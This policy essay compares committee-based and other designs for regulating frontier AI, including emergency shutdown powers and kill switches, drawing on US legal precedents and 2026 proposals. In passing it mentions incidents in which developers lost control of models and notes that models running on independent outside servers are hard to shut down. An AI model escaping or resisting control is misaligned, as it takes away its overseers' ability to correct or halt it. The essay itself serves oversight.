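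### The approval of aducanumab

An official who is free to reject a panel's advice can also avoid asking it the decisive question. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because an early analysis predicted they would fail. Fuller data from one trial later showed that patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes.

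The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 on different grounds. It used its accelerated procedure, which allows approval based on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The measure was the drug's removal of amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain. The FDA had not asked the panel to vote on this approach. Three of the advisers resigned. Two later drugs that clear amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed decline in large trials, which gives the FDA's reasoning some support but does not show that aducanumab worked.

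The panel could not stop the approval, but its public vote probably made other institutions more sceptical. The Cleveland Clinic and some other large hospital systems declined to give the drug. In April 2022 Medicare, which insures most older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

If officials rejected an AI panel's advice, the panel would have less backing from other institutions. Medicare could deter most of aducanumab's likely users by refusing to pay for it, but no single buyer has that influence over a frontier model. A critical opinion might persuade a bank not to use the model, but it would not deter a criminal. The law could make the panel's advice harder to evade by requiring officials to consult it on the actual grounds for their decision and to publish their reasons if they reject its view.

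### The EU's Scientific Panel

The European Union has given its AI advisers, the Scientific Panel, a formal way to start an investigation. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most members are academics. The panel chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as its chair, and its members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who helped write the early definition of frontier AI. Members cannot work for an AI provider during their term, but they may have done so before.

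The panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act sets out the Commission's powers, and European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) specifies the votes and deadlines. An alert could lead to a restriction as follows:

1. Members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the Act's "systemic risk" category. They can begin preparing an alert without being asked.
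2. If they need confidential information, the rapporteur, the member leading the task, can ask the Commission to demand it from the developer. At least a third of the panel, or 20 members, must support the request. The AI Office has two weeks to assess it and may refuse.
3. A simple majority of the panel, or 31 members, votes to issue the alert, which must give the facts and reasons.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to act on the alert or close it. If it asks for more information, the two weeks do not start until the information arrives.
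5. If it acts, the AI Office informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer and, if these are not enough, test the model.
6. The Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

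The panel itself therefore has no power to restrict a model. Steps 2 and 4 could take a month even if nobody asked for more information, and these rules set no deadline for the Commission to finish steps 5 and 6. The procedure suits a risk that builds slowly much better than an incident in progress.

Confidentiality could also weaken the panel's judgement. Only the rapporteur and the contributors assigned to the task, normally two, may see information the Commission obtains from a developer. Thirty-one members might therefore have to vote on an alert when only three had seen the most important evidence. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are unpaid, because the Commission pays only for tasks the AI Office has requested.

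There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert. The European Commission says the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, but the Commission's page on the panel mentioned no alert as of 5 November. The panel could still have issued one, since the Commission is allowed to withhold confidential material.

### Whom a US president can dismiss

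From 1935, the US Supreme Court allowed Congress to give members of independent commissions removal protection, meaning they could be dismissed only for stated causes such as misconduct. On 29 June 2026, the Court ended that protection for the Federal Trade Commission by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had fired the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The majority held that the president must be able to remove at will officials who exercise his executive power.

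The ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* directly covers only one agency, but it probably reaches most similar agencies. The Court treated making binding rules for private parties, judging cases and suing on behalf of the United States as executive power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) notes that the dissenting justices listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) among the agencies affected. Trump had already dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

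An AI commission that licensed models or fined developers would almost certainly exercise executive power in this sense. Congress could still give it five members and long terms, but the president could fire any of them because of a single vote, so the commission would lack the independence Sunstein wanted for his. Congress might still be able to protect the members of a purely advisory panel from being fired, because the Court said that not every office carries executive power.

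The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, the Court refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, while her lawsuit continued. He had accused her of mortgage fraud, which she denied. The majority said she was entitled to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, it reasoned that the Fed follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept free of presidential control.

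The Court relied heavily on the history of central banking, and AI regulation has no comparable history. This weakens the argument supporters of an AI commission could make that AI regulation, like monetary policy, needs protection from short-term politics.

Congress could limit presidential influence by other means. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority to act. If the president's party held three of five seats, a four-vote rule would require it to get at least one vote from outside the party.

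Such a rule also changes which mistakes the commission makes. If five members vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, a simple majority would stop a dangerous model 68% of the time. Requiring four votes to stop a model would lower that to 34%. Requiring four votes to approve a model would raise it to 91%, but the commission would then approve a sound model only 34% of the time. The president could also dismiss the opposition members, as Trump did at the Federal Trade Commission, leaving too few members to reach four votes. Congress would have to specify what happens to a model when the commission cannot act.

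Another lawful design gives an expert panel strong influence but keeps it under a politician's control. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the appointment of a medical task force whose recommendations determine what many insurers must cover. It did so because the health secretary can dismiss the members and block a recommendation before it takes effect. An AI panel could work the same way under the commerce secretary.

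### The case for presidential control

The majority in *Slaughter* bases its argument partly on accountability, citing Alexander Hamilton's 1788 warning that dividing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Suppose an independent AI commission votes 3–2 to approve a model that later disables a power grid. Voters cannot remove the three members who approved it, and the president can truthfully say that he had no control over them, an excuse he would lose if he could dismiss them. This argument is serious when a decision exposes the whole public to danger.

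The majority also doubted that independence produces government by neutral experts. It said that officials freed from the president often become more subservient to Congress, which controls their budgets and can summon them to hearings. Justice Sonia Sotomayor disagreed, warning that the ruling would disrupt agencies that Congress had created to make decisions based on nonpartisan expertise, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

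Elections are a weak check on AI decisions. Voters choose a president every four years on many issues at once, and a president in a second term can't run again. A rare disaster may well happen under a successor, while the benefits of a popular release come immediately. Presidents can also undo their predecessors' policies. In *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn expects policy to swing more between administrations, which would make it harder for developers to rely on long-term safety rules.

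Voters also need to know who made a decision and why. The president could dismiss the officials behind the June 2026 order against Anthropic, but the public never saw enough evidence to judge them. Presidential control would be easier to defend if the law required officials to publish their reasons.

### Replacing the vaccine advisers

Political officials can also control expert advice by replacing the advisers. In June 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed vaccine advisers to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), who had no legal protection against dismissal. He said a clean sweep was necessary to restore public confidence in vaccine science, and named eight replacements two days later. The committee only advises the CDC, but insurers generally have to cover the vaccines it recommends once the agency adopts its advice.

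In December 2025 the new committee voted 8–3 to drop the long-standing recommendation of a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every baby whose mother had tested negative for the virus. In January 2026, without a committee vote, the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children from 17 to 11. In March a federal judge in Boston, Brian Murphy, suspended the appointments of 13 members, along with the votes they had taken and the January changes. He found that the government had probably broken the law on advisory committees, which requires balanced membership.

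Kennedy's defenders can say that voters elected a president who had openly promised him influence over health policy. That would justify rejecting the old committee's advice and explaining why. It is a weaker reason for replacing every adviser, because a minister who appoints people likely to agree with him can present his own policy as independent expert opinion. When the FDA overruled its aducanumab panel, the public could see that the agency and its advisers disagreed.

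An AI panel would be similarly vulnerable if one official appointed all its members. Legislators could stagger the members' terms and divide the appointments among several institutions. A determined administration might still ignore the panel, as the CDC did in January, but would find it harder to claim the panel's support.

### How much courts defer to regulators

Even a commission that keeps the president's support may lose in court. From 1984, US judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, though they may still find an agency's expertise persuasive.

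Suppose Congress let an AI commission restrict any model with "dangerous cyber capabilities", and a developer argued that finding already known software flaws did not count. Before 2024, a court would probably have accepted the commission's interpretation of the phrase if it was reasonable. Now the judge would decide which interpretation is best. The judge would still defer considerably to the commission on facts, such as whether the model had succeeded in 15% of simulated attacks.

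Congress can still give a regulator room for judgement if it does so clearly. A law could cover models that "the commission determines" pose an unreasonable risk, and list the factors that members must consider. A court would check whether the commission had stayed within those limits and explained its decision. Congress would also need to explicitly grant any power to stop releases, because the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation for decisions of great economic importance. A commission that relied on an old law written for another purpose would have a much weaker legal case, as the Commerce Department did when it applied export controls to Anthropic's models.

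### Notice, reasons and review in an emergency

A regulator normally gives a company a hearing before restricting its business, but in an emergency the hearing can come afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets federal inspectors order work at a mine to stop immediately if they find an imminent danger. The mine's operator can ask for temporary relief and must receive an answer within five days. The order expires after 30 days unless officials hold a hearing at or near the mine.

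An emergency order against an AI model would need similar protections. The regulator would have to tell the developer which model the order covers, what to do and by when. It would also have to give written reasons identifying the evidence and the legal power behind the order. Officials could not rely on a better justification invented later, because US courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time. An appeal within the agency, perhaps to a committee, would let experts correct a technical mistake quickly, and court review would let a judge cancel an order that exceeds the regulator's powers.

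California may be the first to test these arrangements. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required large developers to build a "kill switch", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He reconsidered after the hacking incidents of 2026, and the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave officials until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including a kill switch requirement. Four outside experts advised them.

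The resulting report recommends giving the state the power to order an immediate shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The state does not yet have the shutdown power, and legislators could not introduce a bill until 7 December.

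UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the proposed legal limits on emergency orders. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that would work and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state's emergency office would investigate after every order.

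These limits are stricter than those on the June 2026 order, but they leave a judge with a difficult task. A developer would probably ask for a suspension within hours, when the judge would have little evidence and less technical knowledge than either side. A committee's written opinion on the evidence could help the judge if the committee had direct access to the developer's logs.

A shutdown would not always work. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* says the report concedes that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. An order that cut off users outside California could also lead to a constitutional dispute over how far one state's authority extends.

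Unlike Congress, California can still protect its commissioners from dismissal at will, because *Slaughter* concerns the powers of the US president. Members of the state's Public Utilities Commission, for example, can be removed only for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption, and only by a two-thirds vote of each house of the legislature. California could give the same protection to a committee that reviews shutdown orders. The governor could not then dismiss members for keeping a popular model offline, but voters would be unable to hold the governor responsible if the committee restored a dangerous one.

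## Committees compared with other ways to govern frontier AI

A legislature can regulate frontier AI without putting a committee in charge. By mid-July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all called for outside testing of frontier models, but they disagreed about whether the government should be the only final judge, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. At least six regulatory designs were under discussion by the end of the year, and they differ most in how quickly anyone could restrict a model that people already use.

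### A five-member commission

Sunstein would let his commission demand regular reports from AI companies and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. It might sometimes have to consult the secretaries of defence and state and the White House budget director. Companies could challenge its rules and penalties in court, and probably its emergency orders too. Sunstein suggests AI companies might fund the commission but is not sure they should.

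The president could probably dismiss the commissioners at will. Sunstein therefore suggests that the president publicly promise to dismiss them only for cause, and he thinks the promise could matter even though nobody could enforce it. Sunstein doesn't say whether the chair could issue an emergency order alone. Without a rule allowing that, three of the five commissioners would have to study the evidence and agree before the commission could act.

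### An industry-funded standards body

Hassabis argues in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the body should get most of its money from industry because it would need world-class staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. It would use scores on a set of benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier, and might update its tests every three months. Developers would help design the early tests. Later, the body would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

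Once review became compulsory, the body's main power would be to keep a model off the US market until it passed. For models already on sale, Hassabis says developers would "work with" the body to fix critical vulnerabilities, but he doesn't mention a power to withdraw a model. He thinks the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

He also leaves open who could overturn its decisions. A broker disciplined by FINRA can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and then to a federal court. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues that FINRA works only because the SEC supervises it and Congress wrote the securities laws it enforces. The paper also cites the campaign group Better Markets, which found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with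 that support. A standards body for AI would start without a statute to enforce or an experienced agency to supervise it.

### An aviation-style agency and a federal judge

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified outside party would have to test each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. If the model did not meet high safety standards, the government could have its release "blocked or reversed". Amodei doesn't say who would lead the agency, but the FAA has a single administrator. He thinks governments may need stricter rules later, when the most powerful systems resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

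In the framework that accompanied the essay, Anthropic (2026) listed ways to stop such an agency from abusing its power. One would let the agency act only on a specific failing, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, rather than on its own assessment of the risk. Another would require the agency to sue for any remedy, perhaps with a temporary restriction that would end unless a court upheld it within a set period.

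The draft bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress would require the Commerce Department to sue before it could block a model. The department would have to prove to a federal judge that an imminent danger exceeded the bill's threshold (50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage) and explain why a milder measure would not work, according to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026). By contrast, Amodei's essay gives the government the power to block a model and sets no minimum number of casualties.

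The two also differ on how evaluators are funded. Anthropic's framework suggested public or pooled funding, and random assignment of evaluators in high-stakes cases, to stop developers from choosing the most lenient one. The draft would let developers pay evaluators directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The draft would bar every other federal agency from halting a model, but Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, says it would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If Cimino is right, the commerce secretary could still send a letter like the one in June.

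Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than a competing House bill, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft goes further than Anthropic's June framework by letting a judge also halt a developer's internal use of a model. That power would cover incidents like the attack on Hugging Face if the danger were great enough.

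### Licensed private verifiers

California's SB 813 creates a framework for private, independent verification organisations to assess AI models for safety. The state will designate these organisations and oversee their work.

The idea comes from "regulatory markets", which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described in papers from 2019 and 2023. In their scheme, a government sets a target outcome, such as a maximum rate of a given kind of accident, and licenses private regulators that can achieve it. Every developer must hire one of them. The private regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government can revoke the licence of any that miss the target.

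Private verifiers can pay higher salaries than a government office and change their tests without a formal rulemaking. But a developer choosing among them may prefer the least demanding one, so the government has to notice when a verifier is too lenient. That is hard when the harm is a rare disaster, because a licensed verifier could approve dangerous models for years before one caused an accident.

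A verifier assesses models, so someone else would still have to order an immediate shutdown. The experts who advised Governor Newsom in November, including Hadfield, recommended giving the state that power. They also recommended requiring independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News.

### Coordination by the White House

The Trump administration has relied on voluntary promises and a task force. Under the White House Accord, the companies pay for their own auditors and nobody can penalise them for breaking their promises. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered.

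The Super Intelligence Force is made up of serving officials, including its leader, director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force's announced tasks are to coordinate federal policy and consult companies and the public, so a binding restriction would still have to come from a department with legal powers, as it did in June. When the Commerce Department lifted the June controls, it said it "reserves the right to reevaluate" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A company could ask a court to overturn a new order, but access would probably stop first.

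### Lawsuits

Liability law needs no AI regulator. People harmed by a model sue its developer, a court decides whether the developer must pay, and other developers take more care to avoid the same costs. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell compared this approach with regulation. Liability works better when companies understand the risks better than officials do, as AI developers usually would. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm or might never be sued.

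Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets could spend $500 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $50 billion disaster from 5% to 3%. The safeguard saves the public an expected $1 billion, but it saves the company only $200 million, because the company can't lose more than $10 billion. Fear of lawsuits alone would therefore not persuade it to pay for the safeguard. The leading developers are worth far more than $10 billion, but their value could collapse after a disaster. A hospital hit by a cyberattack might also never learn which model the attackers used, and so which developer to sue.

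Courts can sometimes act before any harm occurs. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked for a court order barring further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. If judges grant such requests, they will be making the kind of decisions a regulator makes, but without their own technical staff.

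Liability can also work alongside the other designs. Anthropic's framework says that obeying federal rules should not by itself protect a developer from lawsuits under state law.

### A disputed warning on a Friday

A hypothetical case shows how the designs would differ in practice. A developer runs a newly released model on its own servers. On Friday afternoon, an outside tester reports that the model wrote working attacks on hospital computer systems in 7 of 20 attempts. The developer replies that older models can do the same and refuses to withdraw it. Full testing takes ten days, so results will arrive on the second Monday. The comparison assumes that each proposal is in force as its supporters describe it.

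| Design | Who can act by the first Monday | On what evidence | Likelier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's commission | A majority of commissioners | The report, the developer's reply and any records the commission demands | False approval, until a majority agrees |
| Hassabis's standards body | Only the developer | The body's own tests from before the release, plus the report | False approval |
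| Amodei's agency | The agency's head | An outside evaluator's assessment | False restriction |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Proof of an imminent danger above the threshold | False approval |
| Private verifiers | Only the developer | The verifier's earlier assessment, plus the report | False approval |
| White House coordination | The commerce secretary, using export controls | Whatever officials have heard | False restriction |
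| Lawsuits | A judge, if a state or another party with grounds sues | Sworn statements from both sides | False approval |

The entries for errors are judgements about incentives and could be wrong. The head of an aviation-style agency would have reason to fear blame for an attack on a hospital, yet the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. A commerce secretary might also hesitate to restrict a company the president favours.

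Anthropic's draft would give a registered evaluator 72 hours to report an imminent danger, so the Commerce Department might not learn of a Friday afternoon finding until Monday afternoon, delaying the start of the case. The department would then have to show that the hospital attacks could plausibly harm more than 50 people and that measures such as limiting the model to vetted users would not be enough. A judge who had heard the developer's reply might well want to see the results from older models before ruling.

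Cimino says Anthropic wants courts to act as quickly in an AI emergency as they can for urgent workplace dangers. Zvi objects that workplace accidents are limited in scale, but a mistake about frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He would halt the model first and let the developer challenge the order quickly in court. He admits that officials could abuse that power, particularly by threatening to use it.

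If most such reports are exaggerated, the designs that tend towards false approval would often be right, and the model would stay available with nobody harmed. But when a report is accurate, attackers have ten days to use the model. If the model is open-weight, no decision-maker in the table could do much by Monday.

### Should a committee be the main body?

The six designs can be combined. For example, a committee could set the standards and review disputed cases, one official could act in emergencies, and courts could check both. Whether this is better than a committee acting alone depends on how much harm a few days' delay would do.

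In the Friday case, suppose the committee's staff can run a quick test by the first Monday, the test gives the right answer 80% of the time, and the members follow its result. If the tester's warning is correct and the committee acts alone, the public is exposed for three days over the weekend. There is a 20% chance that the test misses the danger and exposure lasts another seven days, so the average exposure is 4.4 days (3 + 0.2 × 7). The same reasoning gives the other figures.

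| Arrangement | Average days of exposure if the warning is right | Average days of needless shutdown if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model stays online until full tests finish | 10 | 0 |
| Committee decides on Monday | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Official restricts on Friday, committee reviews on Monday | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| Official restricts on Friday until full tests finish | 0 | 10 |

If the warning has a 30% chance of being right, the committee acting alone does best when a day of exposure does between about 0.6 and 2.3 times as much harm as a day of shutdown. The mixed design does best between about 2.3 and 9.3 times. Above that, the official's order should stay in force until the full tests finish. The committee's Monday review is therefore worth having across a wide range of these ratios, though the committee should not always act first.

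This calculation assumes that the official restricts a model whenever a tester raises the alarm. A competitor could exploit that by paying for alarming reports. The committee could reduce this risk by publishing a minimum standard for reports, such as requiring the tester to run the same attempts on an older model. The review also depends on the accuracy of the quick test. If the test is right 60% of the time, the mixed design leaves the public exposed for 2.8 days on average when the warning is right and shuts the model down for 5.8 days when the warning is wrong.

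The closest real proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The largest developers would undergo continuing assessments by licensed private verifiers, and the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders, as BillTrack50 summarises it. According to Rep. Trahan's office (2026), an order would work as follows:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary finding and issues a provisional order. The developer first receives notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
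2. The provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
3. Each order states its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The secretary must lift it once the developer has met those conditions or the danger has passed.
4. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to the federal courts in Washington.

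In the Friday case, the secretary could restrict the model that evening and would have to lift the order if the full tests showed no danger. PolicyRisk puts the civil penalty for disobeying an order at up to $10 million per violation per day, so a developer would have good reason to comply while challenging the order. The bill has no standing committee, but Congress could add one to write the technical standard for emergency orders and hear the developer's challenge. A judge would then check whether the secretary had legal authority and whether the committee had explained its decision, without repeating the tests.

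The case for making a committee the main body is strongest for setting thresholds and conducting pre-release reviews, because members have weeks or months to work and can combine different kinds of expertise. But a single administrator with good staff could do the same work and would be easier to hold responsible. Groups outperformed individuals in the laboratory experiments, but none of those experiments compared a group with an official who had heard the same advice.

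### The risk of blurred responsibility

A mixed design lets decision-makers blame one another when something goes wrong. Suppose the official leaves the model online that Friday because the tester's report falls just short of the committee's standard, and attackers then use the model to disable several hospitals. The official can blame the committee for setting the standard too high, and the committee can reply that the official had discretion to act anyway. If a judge had already suspended a similar order, both could blame the court.

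The FRONTIER Act could make it hard to tell who was responsible for a mistake. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes an office that would license the verifiers, read incident reports and revise the coverage thresholds, while the secretary would issue emergency orders after consulting it. If the office read a warning and the secretary didn't act on it, investigators would have to find out what each had told the other. The office would also have only 180 days from the bill's passage to write its required rules, so haste might cause some early mistakes.

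A law can reduce the confusion by naming one decision-maker for each stage. The official would decide alone until the committee met, and the committee's vote would then replace the official's decision. Both would publish their reasons, so that voters could tell what each knew when the model stayed online. Such a law would have helped at Three Mile Island, where the governor received conflicting advice from people who all seemed to speak for the same agency.

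The objection still has some force, because voters will find it harder to keep track of an official, a committee and a court than of one administrator whom the president can dismiss. But the dispute over who had analysed the evidence for the June order showed that putting one person in charge does not guarantee clear responsibility either.

### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

Sunstein published his design in September as notes he called "preliminary, incomplete, and tentative". Hassabis had hoped his standards body would be operating before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. In early December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still described that body as an idea. They would prefer a new federal agency that also covers competition and data protection. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly told President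 Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

Congress has not created Amodei's proposed agency. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said in October it would revise its draft bill after safety advocates complained that the bill would make dangerous models harder to stop. The promised changes include a narrower override of state laws. Cimino also said that the standard for halting a model must not be so high that nobody uses the power, though he did not commit to a new standard.

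California's verifier scheme is the furthest along of the new designs. Newsom has signed SB 813 and told state agencies to speed up their work on it, but as of early December the state had not designated any verifiers. The White House Accord is in operation, and the Super Intelligence Force's recommendations are due around 1 February 2027. Courts can hear liability claims under existing law.

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only less strict state laws. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington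 block?*.

Democrats will control both houses in January, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 votes it needs to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin expects that a strong bill could win that many votes only after another alarming incident, and he advises supporters to draft it beforehand.
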